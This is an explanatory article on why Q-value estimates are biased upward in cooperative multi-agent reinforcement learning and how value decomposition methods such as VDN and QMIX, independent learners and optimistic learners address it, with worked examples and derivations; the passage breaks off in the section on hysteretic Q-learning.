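# Overestimation of action values in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what value decomposition does about it

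## Background: how a team of agents learns and uses action values

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In the cooperative multi-agent version, several agents learn at once and all receive the same reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of coordinating self-driving cars with traffic signals and running a factory with many interacting parts. Many methods for such teams build on Q-learning, in which the agents estimate how good each action is and take the one with the highest estimate. Those estimates tend to be too high, for reasons that depend on what they estimate, how learning changes them and how a team stores them.

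Five robots delivering packages in a warehouse are an example of a cooperative team. At every time step, each robot moves north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. Whenever any robot delivers a package, the whole team receives one point, and no robot receives points of its own. A joint action consists of one action for every agent, all taken at the same time step. With n agents and m actions each, there are mⁿ joint actions, so five robots have 5⁵ = 3,125 and ten robots have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

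### The formal model

The usual model for this kind of problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes it in full. The state s is the true condition of the whole environment, which here means the location of every robot, shelf and package. When the team takes joint action u in state s, it receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a fixed probability.

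Each robot gets only its own observation, perhaps the few metres of floor around it, and doesn't see the state. One observation can leave out a lot, so an agent normally acts on its history τᵢ, the record of what it has seen and done. Amato points out that agents acting on the latest observation alone can do arbitrarily worse. A policy is a rule that turns a history into an action, or into probabilities for the actions, and a joint policy consists of one such rule per agent. At least one of the best joint policies is always deterministic, so in principle a team loses nothing by choosing one fixed action for each history. The worst-case difficulty of finding such a policy is essentially doubly exponential, far greater than for the same problem with one agent who sees everything.

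What the team tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) used γ = 0.99 in a small test game. At that value, one point for a package delivered a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return when the team takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. The team's action is the joint action u, so the action value in state s is written Q(s, u). When the agents see only part of the state, the joint history τ replaces s, giving Q(τ, u).

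### Q-learning

Nobody gives the agents the true action values. Q-learning starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them one experience at a time. Suppose the team took joint action u in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′. The algorithm then computes a learning target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, u′),

where the maximum runs over every joint action u′ open to the team in the next state. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

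Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α [y − Q(s, u)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the estimate rises from 4 to 4.24. The team observed only the reward of 1 in that target, and the other 5.4 comes from the estimate for the next state. Building targets from other estimates is called bootstrapping.

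When a single agent sees the full state, Q-learning converges under fairly mild conditions, including enough exploration and a shrinking learning rate. The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, is then optimal.

A table with one entry per state and action is feasible only in small problems. Deep Q-learning puts a neural network in its place and trains the network to make the squared difference between y and Q(s, u) small. Three further devices appear in almost every method for teams:

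- The replay buffer is a store of past experiences. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes training on random samples from such a store, so that one experience can serve many updates.
- The target network is an older copy of the value network, refreshed at intervals. It supplies the next-state values in y, which would otherwise shift with every training step.
- Epsilon-greedy exploration means that an agent takes a random action with probability ε and its greedy action otherwise.

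Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of up to 27 units in the computer game StarCraft II. They kept the latest 5,000 episodes in the buffer, refreshed the target network every 200 episodes, and lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps. Their agents used recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the history from one step to the next.

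Agents use the maximum both to choose an action and to compute the learning target. It is easy to compute for one robot with five actions, but for the whole team it ranges over 3,125 joint actions, and training repeats the calculation for every experience drawn from the buffer.

### Three ways to store the team's values

The most direct approach treats the team as one large agent, with a single table or network over joint actions. Any single-agent method then applies. But a network that outputs one value per action now needs 3,125 outputs, and the system has to gather all the robots' observations before any robot can move. Central control also doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Sunehag and colleagues found that it consistently failed even on fairly simple two-player tasks. In one experiment, one agent did the work while the other stayed "lazy". They suggest that once one agent has a useful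 policy, the other's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team reward, which discourages the second agent from learning.

In independent learning, the opposite extreme, each robot runs Q-learning on its own five actions, with values Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ), and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The team stores 25 numbers per situation, and the robots don't need to communicate. But because the teammates are also learning, each robot's environment keeps changing, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Independent Q-learning can still perform well in practice.

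Value decomposition lies in between. It computes an estimate of the team's action value, usually written Q_tot, from one utility per agent. A utility is an agent's score for an action, given only that agent's history. The five robots again need 25 numbers, but training now fits them jointly to the team's return.

Such methods rely on centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions, and often to the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during training but not during execution.

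| Method | Numbers per situation (5 agents, 5 actions) | What an agent needs in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| Joint values | 3,125 | Every agent's observations |
| Independent learners | 25 | Its own history |
| Value decomposition | 25, plus a rule for combining them | Its own history |

### The condition that makes decomposition useful

Twenty-five utilities are of little help if the team must still try all 3,125 combinations to find the best one. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the property that removes the search: Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. Utilities Q₁ to Qₙ satisfy it for a joint action value Q if

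argmax Q(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)),

where argmax stands for the action at which the maximum occurs. In words, the best joint action consists of each agent's own highest-utility action.

The two sides of the IGM equation can differ when several joint actions tie for best. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle and do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, and badly otherwise. If each robot's utility is higher for "left", the robots will pick one of the two best joint actions, but the equation fails because keeping right is also optimal. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states IGM as a subset relation, which requires every combination of individually best actions to be among the best joint actions. Utilities that favour "left" for both robots satisfy this condition, but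 utilities that are tied for both robots do not, because one robot might then go left and the other right.

IGM constrains only which action has the highest value, not the values themselves. It also links the utilities to the function they decompose, which in practice is the learned Q_tot. Whether the greedy action for Q_tot is also the best one in the environment depends on how well Q_tot fits the true action values.

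### VDN and QMIX

The simplest decomposition is a sum. Sunehag and colleagues introduced it as value decomposition networks, or VDN:

Q_tot(τ, u) = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ).

They motivated it with the case where the reward itself is a sum of parts, each depending on one agent's observations and actions. The proof that a sum satisfies IGM is short, and *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives it. If each agent switches from its action in any joint action to the one with its highest utility, every term stays the same or rises, so the total cannot fall. The learning target is also easy to compute, because it is the reward plus γ times the sum of the agents' separate maxima in the next state.

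VDN adjusts all the agents' utilities together by backpropagating the error in the team value through their sum. No agent has a reward of its own, so a utility need not equal any expected return. For example, adding 3 to all of one robot's utilities and subtracting 3 from all of another's leaves Q_tot unchanged.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues presented in 2018, starts from the observation that a full sum is more than IGM requires. It is enough that the team value never decreases when a utility rises:

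Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The function f is a small neural network called the mixing network. The method takes the absolute values of its weights on the utilities, so they cannot be negative. Other networks, called hypernetworks, take the true state as input and produce those weights, so the same utilities can combine differently in different states. The designers did not feed the state directly into the mixing network, because the team value then could not fall as a state feature rose, and a feature may well be good for the team up to a point and bad beyond it.

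The argument for IGM is the same as for VDN, but applied one agent at a time. If agent 1 switches from its action in any joint action to its highest-utility action, its utility does not fall, so Q_tot does not fall. The same is true as each of the other agents switches in turn, so no joint action has a higher Q_tot than the one in which every agent takes its highest-utility action. To compute a learning target, the algorithm therefore finds each agent's highest utility and passes these n values through the mixing network once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of agents. After training, the team can discard the mixing network, since each agent needs only its own utilities to act.

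Additivity and monotonicity are each sufficient for IGM, but Son and colleagues stress that neither is necessary. VDN and QMIX cannot represent some team values for which utilities satisfying IGM exist.

### A worked example with two robots

Suppose two of the robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy crate, and each can wait or lift. The payoffs below come from a test game in Rashid and colleagues' 2020 article, where the actions are called A and B.

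| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 lifts | 1 | 8 |

Give each robot a utility of 0 for waiting and 1 for lifting. Write x and y for the utilities of the actions they take, and combine them as

Q_tot = x + y + 6 max(0, x + y − 1).

This function never decreases when x or y rises, and it reproduces the table exactly: 0 if both wait, 1 if one lifts, and 2 + 6 = 8 if both lift. Each robot compares its own two utilities and lifts, so they reach the best cell without looking at the table. This saves nothing with two robots, since there are four utilities and four cells, but five robots with five actions each look at 25 numbers instead of 3,125.

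A plain sum cannot reproduce this table, because in any sum the two cells where the robots act alike must have the same total as the two where they differ, and here the totals are 8 and 2. When Rashid and colleagues trained both methods under purely random exploration, QMIX learned 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 8.00, while VDN learned −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. All four of VDN's values are off by more than 1, but its highest value is still in the cell where both robots lift, so a greedy team would choose the right actions with either method.

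The crate game was the second step of the experiment. In the first step, agent 1 alone chose between it and a safe game that paid 7 whatever the agents did. With γ at 0.99, the first-step values should be about 7.92 for the crate game and 6.93 for the safe one, and QMIX learned both. VDN learned about 6.35 for the crate game and 6.94 for the safe one, so its team chose the safe game and received 7 instead of 8. VDN's greedy action in the crate game was correct, but it underestimated the maximum value there, and the learning target carried that error back to the first step.

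## Why the largest of many noisy estimates is too high

VDN undervalued the crate game because a sum could not match the payoffs. Random errors instead make some estimates too high and others too low, but the largest estimate is still too high on average.

Suppose a robot can reach a shelf by two routes, both worth 10, and its estimate of each route's value is either 9 or 11 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 unless both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time. The larger estimate therefore averages ¾ × 11 + ¼ × 9 = 10.5, so a learning target that uses it is on average 0.5 too high before discounting.

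The general argument is short. Write Q(a) for the true value of action a and Q̂(a) for its estimate, and suppose every estimate is correct on average, so that E[Q̂(a)] = Q(a). The largest estimate is never below the estimate for any particular action b, so

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ E[Q̂(b)] = Q(b).

This is true of every b, including the best action, and therefore

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max Q(a).

The difference between the two sides is the maximization bias. It is zero only if a truly best action has the highest estimate every time.

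Decision analysts call a close relative of this bias the optimizer's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it in 2006 for the disappointment that people can expect if they regularly pick the option with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example of two equally good options, which works like the two routes above. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the larger one is too low as often as it is too high, and the bias disappears. If they always err in opposite directions, one of the routes always looks worth 11, and the bias doubles to a full point. This dependence matters a good deal for teams because estimates for different joint actions can share much of their error.

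The bias can arise without random rewards or any other randomness, as Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. They took a problem with ten actions, all equally good in any given state, and fitted one polynomial per action to the exact true values at a few states. Each polynomial used a slightly different set of states, so the ten curves differed between those states, and the highest curve lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial that passed through every sampled point had larger errors between the points and overestimated more.

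### Equal true values and bounded errors

Thrun and Schwartz first calculated the maximization bias in Q-learning in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They assumed that all k actions have the same true value and that the errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The bias is then the average of the largest error.

One error is at most x with probability (x + e)/2e. All k of them are at most x with probability ((x + e)/2e)ᵏ. Now rescale the largest error M to run from 0 to 1 by writing Y = (M + e)/2e. The probability that Y is at most y is yᵏ, its density is k yᵏ⁻¹, and its average is

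E[Y] = ∫₀¹ y · k yᵏ⁻¹ dy = k/(k + 1).

Since M = 2eY − e, the bias is

E[M] = 2e · k/(k + 1) − e = e (k − 1)/(k + 1).

The learning target contains γ times this amount. Thrun and Schwartz also showed that errors of this kind cause the largest bias when the true values are equal, so the bias in any other state is between zero and this amount.

For one robot with five actions, the formula gives a bias of 4/6 of e, or 0.67e. Two robots have 25 joint actions and a bias of 0.92e, and five robots have 3,125 and a bias of 0.9994e. Most of the increase comes with the second robot, because the largest error cannot exceed e and is usually close to that limit with 25 joint actions. So although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots, the bias under these assumptions levels off just below e.

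### Errors without a limit

Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing as actions are added, though slowly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give a bound for a team of n agents with m actions each, where every joint action has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ:

bias ≤ σ √(2 ln mⁿ) = σ √(2n ln m).

To derive it, let M again be the largest of K = mⁿ errors and take any t > 0. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)]. That in turn is at most the sum of E[exp(tε)] over all K errors, because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. For a Gaussian error each term equals exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

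E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

For five agents with five actions each, the bound is about 4.0σ. The table compares this bound with the average of the largest error, for both kinds of error.

| Agents (5 actions each) | Joint actions | Bias, uniform errors | Bias, Gaussian errors | Gaussian bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
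| 1 | 5 | 0.67e | 1.16σ | 1.79σ |
| 2 | 25 | 0.92e | 1.97σ | 2.54σ |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.9994e | 3.6σ | 4.01σ |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.9999998e | 5.3σ | 5.67σ |

The bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. Going from one robot to ten multiplies the number of joint actions by almost two million, but the bias under Gaussian noise by less than five.

The bound holds even if the errors are correlated, but it is then often far above the actual bias. It is a good guide only when the errors are close to independent, as they roughly are in a table over joint actions. For the five robots, such a table holds 3,125 separate values, and each one changes only when the team takes that joint action. The errors are still not fully independent, since different entries can bootstrap from the same next state.

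VDN, by contrast, computes all 3,125 values from 25 utilities. Two joint actions that differ only in what one robot does share four of their five utilities, and so share most of their error. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the bound to motivate a correction for such decomposed values, although the assumption of mⁿ separate errors fits them poorly. Fu, Zhao and Zhang (2020), in *Reducing Overestimation in Value Mixing for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the errors are in the utilities. If the true values are equal and the errors are uniform, the bias of a plain sum is then n times the bias for one agent, or 3.33e for five robots, and it does not level off as the team grows. But e is now the error of a single utility, so 3.33e and 0.9994e are not directly comparable.

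Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the overestimate without assuming that the errors are independent, and it shows how far dependence can reduce the bias. If all k true values are equal, the errors sum to zero and their mean square is C, the largest estimate is at least √(C/(k − 1)) too high. With C = 1, this bound is 0.5 for five actions and only 0.018 for 3,125. The overestimate is this small only when one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high by the same amount, which is not typical. Still, the number of joint actions alone does not determine the size of the bias.

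### Fewer samples for each joint action

The table above keeps σ fixed as the team grows. In practice σ grows too, because a larger team divides its experience among more joint actions.

The simplest case is an estimate that averages observed returns. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, notes that such an average is unbiased for each action, and that its error consists entirely of variance, which falls as samples accumulate. Suppose a team has T samples from one situation and spreads them evenly over mⁿ joint actions. Each joint action gets T/mⁿ of them. If single returns have standard deviation s, the average for one joint action has standard deviation

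σ = s √(mⁿ/T),

which grows exponentially with n.

Suppose there are 100,000 samples and returns have a standard deviation of 10. A single robot with five actions can try each one 20,000 times, so the standard error σ of each estimate is 0.07 and the maximization bias is about 0.08. Five such robots have 3,125 joint actions and can try each only 32 times, which raises σ to 1.77 and the bias to about 6.3, some 76 times as large. Having more candidates multiplies the bias by about 3, and having fewer samples of each multiplies it by 25. When people blame overestimation on the exponential number of joint actions, most of the effect they describe is probably due to this shortage of data.

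With ten robots, the same 100,000 samples cover at most about 1% of the joint actions. The rest have no samples to average, so each of their estimates is either an initial value or a network's extrapolation.

Real teams also sample joint actions unevenly. With epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.05, each of the five robots takes its greedy action 96% of the time, so all five do so together about 82% of the time. Any particular joint action in which all five choose non-greedy actions has a probability of one in ten billion. The estimate for the greedy joint action can therefore become quite accurate while most of the others remain rough.

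### How bootstrapping adds the bias up

The bias described so far comes from taking a single maximum. Q-learning uses that maximum in a learning target, and later uses the resulting estimate to compute other targets.

Suppose that taking the maximum adds a bias b at every next state, on top of any overestimation already in the estimates there. If the estimates are right to begin with, one round of updates leaves them γb too high. In the second round, the next-state values are already γb too high and the maximum adds another b, so the new estimates are γ(b + γb) = γb + γ²b too high. Continuing in this way gives

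γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ).

The total is 9b at γ = 0.9, 19b at 0.95 and 99b at 0.99. If the task ends soon, the total is smaller, about 9.5b with ten backups left and γ = 0.99.

With uniform errors of at most 0.1, one robot with five actions has a bias of 0.067 per backup, and at γ = 0.99 its estimates end up 6.6 too high. A joint table for five such robots has 3,125 actions and a bias of 0.0999 per backup, so its estimates end up 9.9 too high. The additional actions raise the final error by half, while bootstrapping multiplies the per-backup bias by 99 in both cases.

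Treating b as constant is a simplification. As a table receives more data, its errors and b both shrink, and the estimates can still converge to the true values. But a network that cannot fit the values exactly keeps some error however long it trains.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out what the accumulated bias does to a robot that receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. Its true action values fall by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so the robot can get there by moving towards higher values. Let c be the largest possible bias per backup, e(k − 1)/(k + 1). If every backup adds c, the estimates far from the goal approach γc/(1 − γ). Once that number is above 1, the estimates rise with distance and point the robot the wrong way. This happens when

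γ > 1/(1 + c).

With five actions and e = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9375, well below the 0.99 that is common in deep Q-learning.

They also considered a milder case, in which only the first value along the path is wrong. For a 60-step path with five actions available at each step, they expected learning to fail at any discount factor if e exceeded 0.0094, less than one per cent of the reward at the goal. With infinitely many actions, that limit falls only to about 0.0063, so the length of the task again matters more than the number of actions.

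In their simulations, a robot with five possible movements had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Even the best approximation method failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the weaker methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could exceed 1. Changing the discount factor also changed everything that depends on it, so the results fit the theory but don't isolate overestimation as the cause.

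### When the greedy action changes

If every action's estimate is 20 points too high, the greedy action stays the same. Errors also do no harm when one action is so far ahead that they can't close the gap. That action then always has the highest estimate, and the maximum has zero bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected games to be close to this second case, since a position often has only a few good moves. A warehouse full of robots looks more like fine-grained navigation, where they expected the bias to be near its largest possible value because many movements lead to about equally good places.

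Smith and Winkler calculated the cases in between for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, whose estimates have independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment figures below come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, which replaces the incorrect ones in their original article.

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Average excess of the highest estimate over the chosen option's true value |
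|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 (all three are equally good) | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The last column combines two quantities. At Δ = 1 the highest estimate averages 1.22, and the maximization bias is the 0.22 by which this exceeds the best option's true value. The other 0.32 is the value lost by choosing a worse option 27% of the time. In Q-learning, overestimation usually means both together. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), for example, defines it as how far an estimate exceeds the true value under the current greedy policy, which may itself choose poor actions.

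The bias is largest in states where all actions are equally good. No choice can be wrong there, but the bias can cause a wrong choice one step earlier, when the team decides which state to enter. For example, suppose a team must choose between an open floor, where every joint action is worth 10, and a narrow aisle, where one joint action is worth 10.8 and all the others are worth far less. Errors are uniform between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. The highest estimate in the aisle always belongs to the best joint action, so it averages the correct value, 10.8. On the open floor, the highest estimate averages 10.67 for one robot, 10.92 for two and 10.9994 for five. On average, a lone robot's learning targets will therefore correctly favour the aisle, while those of a team with a joint table will favour the open floor.

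Van Hasselt's roulette experiment is an extreme case of unequal bias. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about five cents, or walk away for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to all the actions, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates, valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. It overestimated the bets almost equally, but it did not overestimate walking away, which ended the game and so had no next-state maximum in its update. The greedy action was therefore to keep betting. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, but the greedy action was still wrong.

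For deep networks, the best early evidence comes from 49 Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a standard deep Q-network and found overestimation in every game. In Pong it was slight, and the network still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew enormously. To test whether overestimation was lowering the scores, the researchers changed only the learning target, choosing the next action with one network and taking that action's value from another. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the score in Asterix rose from 70% to 180% and the median over all games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. This is good evidence that overestimation did harm, though not in every game. In Centipede, the same change cut the score from 63% to 21%.

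### Measuring the bias as actions are added

Few experiments vary the number of actions and hold everything else fixed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, with one agent that stays in a single state forever. Every action gave a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so every true action value was 0. They used a discount factor of 0.95 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

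They also tested Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables and uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it.

| Number of actions | Highest value, Q-learning | Highest value, Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.64 | −27.37 |
| 40 | 32.84 | −40.23 |
| 60 | 36.72 | −48.87 |
| 80 | 39.60 | −53.48 |

Both errors grew with the number of actions, in opposite directions. Q-learning's error rose by a factor of 1.6 between 20 and 80 actions. If the estimation errors were Gaussian with a fixed spread, having more actions to choose from would explain a factor of 1.3. The rest probably comes from having less data per action. Bootstrapping also enlarges the error. If the estimates had settled, a bias of only 1.3 per backup would produce an error of 24.64 at γ = 0.95. Q-learning's error was nearly proportional to the noise, as the Gaussian formula predicts. With 40 actions, doubling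 the standard deviation of the rewards from 10 to 20 raised it from 32.84 to 65.30.

The underestimation is harder to explain. Van Hasselt proved that choosing with one set of samples and valuing with another gives no bias when the true values are equal, as they are here. His proof covers a single estimate made from samples collected in advance. In this experiment, the estimates influence which actions the agent tries next and are used to compute their own later targets, so the proof does not apply. One possible cause is that the agent rarely retries actions that gave unlucky early rewards, so their estimates stay low.

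Li, Tan and colleagues propose a compromise called action intersection. One table picks the K actions it values most, and the learning target uses the other table's highest value among those K. Setting K to 1 gives Double Q-learning, and setting it to the full number of actions makes each table take an ordinary maximum over the other's values. The true value was 0, and with 80 actions the estimate was −7.96 at K = 5, −0.62 at K = 6 and 4.09 at K = 7. The bias nearly vanished at the best K, which was 3 for 20 actions and 6 for 80. The researchers could identify the best K because they knew the true value, but in a real task one would have to tune K by the returns the agent earns.

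Eighty actions is also fewer than the 125 joint actions of three warehouse robots. The experiment confirms that the bias grows with the number of actions for a single learner that stores its values in a table, which is the case closest to learning joint values. The learner has no teammates, so the experiment leaves out the further error that teammates' changing behaviour causes when each agent learns on its own.

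## Independent learners: teammates as a source of noise

A robot that learns on its own has as few values to store as a single learner without teammates, but its teammates' choices make the same action pay differently each time. Ming Tan tested this kind of independent Q-learning in 1993. Agent i updates its own table by

Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) + α [r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, u′ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, uᵢ)],

where the maximum covers only its own m actions. If its errors were no larger than those of a joint table, its maximization bias would therefore be smaller.

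But its errors often are larger. The reward r depends on what the whole team did, while the update records only uᵢ. In a game that ends after one step, the value that agent i approaches is

Qᵢ(uᵢ) = Σ π(u₋ᵢ) r(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ),

where u₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions and π(u₋ᵢ) for their probability. It is an average over the teammates' behaviour, and each sample of it contains whatever they happened to do.

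### The bias from one random teammate

Suppose two robots meet in an aisle and receive 10 points if they keep to the same side.

| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 keeps left | 10 | 0 |
| Robot 1 keeps right | 0 | 10 |

If robot 2 chooses at random, both of robot 1's actions are worth 5, and individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 5. After robot 1 has tried each action once, its higher estimate is 10 unless both tries failed, so it averages 7.5, which is 2.5 too high. With four tries of each action the bias is 1.37, and with 100 tries it is 0.28. A joint table has no such error in this game because its four payoffs never vary, so one try of each is enough. The independent learner has the larger bias even though it chooses among two actions instead of four.

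Averaging over 100 tries makes sense only if robot 2 behaves the same way throughout. Because teammates learn too, independent learners often keep a constant learning rate, which gives recent payoffs more weight but never lets the noise die out. If payoffs have variance σ², the variance V of an estimate settles where V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives

V = ασ²/(2 − α).

With α = 0.1 and σ = 5, each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.15, and the larger of two such estimates is on average about 0.65 too high, however long the robots train. In a longer task, bootstrapping adds up the bias from each step.

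Noise increases with the number of teammates. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.05, that is 23% for five agents and 40% for ten. They also tested independent Q-learning in a game that heavily penalizes poor coordination. With fixed payoffs, Q-learning found a best joint action in every run with two to five agents. When one payoff was random, it succeeded in 98% of runs with three agents and 6% with four, although the larger team trained longer. The researchers tuned the exploration schedules by trial and error, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

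Taking the maximum over only a few actions is still an advantage if something else controls the errors. For that reason, Greedy UnMixing later combines individual values with a conservative penalty.

### Old experience with teammates who have changed

A replay buffer adds an error unrelated to taking a maximum. Suppose robot 2 kept left for a long time and switched to keeping right 1,000 episodes ago, while robot 1 tried both sides equally often. A buffer of 5,000 episodes now holds 4,000 from before the switch. Robot 1's estimates, fitted to the whole buffer, are 8 for left and 2 for right, but the true values are now 0 and 10. Its greedy action, left, is therefore wrong, and its estimate for that action is 8 points too high. The two estimates become equal only after another 1,500 episodes.

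Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tried two remedies in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The first gives each stored experience an importance weight: the probability of the teammates' recorded actions under their current policies, divided by the probability under their policies when the experience was stored. In the aisle, episodes from before the switch would get a weight of zero. The method requires knowing the teammates' policies. Its weights can also vary wildly, so the researchers clipped them to between 0.01 and 2. The second remedy adds the training iteration and the exploration rate ε to each observation as a "fingerprint", so that the network can learn different values for different stages of the teammates' training.

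"Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" tested two remedies for stale replay data, fingerprints and importance weights, in StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five. Replay without either remedy beat no replay in every comparison, so even stale data helped. For networks without memory, fingerprints improved scores greatly and importance weights only slightly. Recurrent networks gained less, and in the smaller battles neither remedy helped them. Their histories already showed whether teammates were acting at random, and a simple linear model could estimate the exploration rate ε from a network's internal state. The experiment didn't measure errors in the action values, so it doesn't show how much overestimation the stale data caused.

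According to Amato, replay also makes learning unstable if each agent draws its own random sample, because teammates then learn from different episodes at the same time. Agents can avoid this by sharing a random seed, so that they all draw the same episodes and time steps.

### When a good joint action looks bad

Noise and stale data can both disappear and leave an independent learner with the wrong greedy action. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998:

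| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play a. But Matignon and colleagues calculate that if agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's expected reward is −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Agent 1 therefore prefers c, and agent 2 does too for the same reason. If agent 2 then always plays c, agent 1 still gets a higher reward from c (5) than from a (0).

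This error is called relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer an inferior joint action because the individual actions in it do better with arbitrary teammates. More data do not fix it, because −6.33 is the correct value of a with a random teammate, and is too low only compared with the 11 that a could earn with a cooperating one. If agent 2 plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c, then a is worth 26p − 15 to agent 1 and c is worth 2.5(1 − p). Agent 2 has to play a more than 61% of the time before a becomes agent 1's best choice.

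Having more actions can make this worse. *DMQL Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022) considers two hunters who earn r if both try to catch their prey and lose p if only one does. With four actions and a random partner, trying to catch the prey is worth (r − 3p)/4 and any other action is worth −p/4, so catching looks worse once p exceeds r/2. With six actions, the threshold falls to r/4 because a random partner joins the catch less often.

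### Optimistic learners

One way out is to assume that teammates caused the bad results and will do better later. Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, from 2000, never lowers an estimate:

Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) ← max{Qᵢ(s, uᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, u′ᵢ)}.

In the climbing game, agent 1's values become 11, 7 and 5, the best each action can achieve, so agent 1 chooses a. To settle ties, such as the one between left and right in the aisle, each agent also keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher value. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds an optimal joint policy if the agents see the full state and rewards and transitions are deterministic.

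With random rewards, the same rule overestimates actions that were merely lucky. Suppose the 7 in the climbing game becomes 14 or 0 with equal probability. The value of b rises to 14 the first time the agents receive that reward and stays there, so it exceeds the value of a. Unlike the error of an average, the error of a running maximum also grows with more data. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the maximum is on average 1.5 too high after ten tries and 3.2 too high after a thousand. Dam's deep version of the method therefore lets stored maxima decay.

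Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, does lower its estimates, but more slowly than it raises them. It uses a learning rate α when the target is above the current estimate and a smaller rate β when it is below. To see where the estimates settle, take action a with a random teammate, so that the payoffs 11, −30 and 0 are equally likely. The average upward and downward movements balance when

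α(11 − Q) = β(Q + 30) + βQ, so Q = (11α − 30β)/(α + 2β).

The same calculation for the other actions, with the random payoff of 14 or 0 included, gives agent 1's long-run values for different ratios of β to α.

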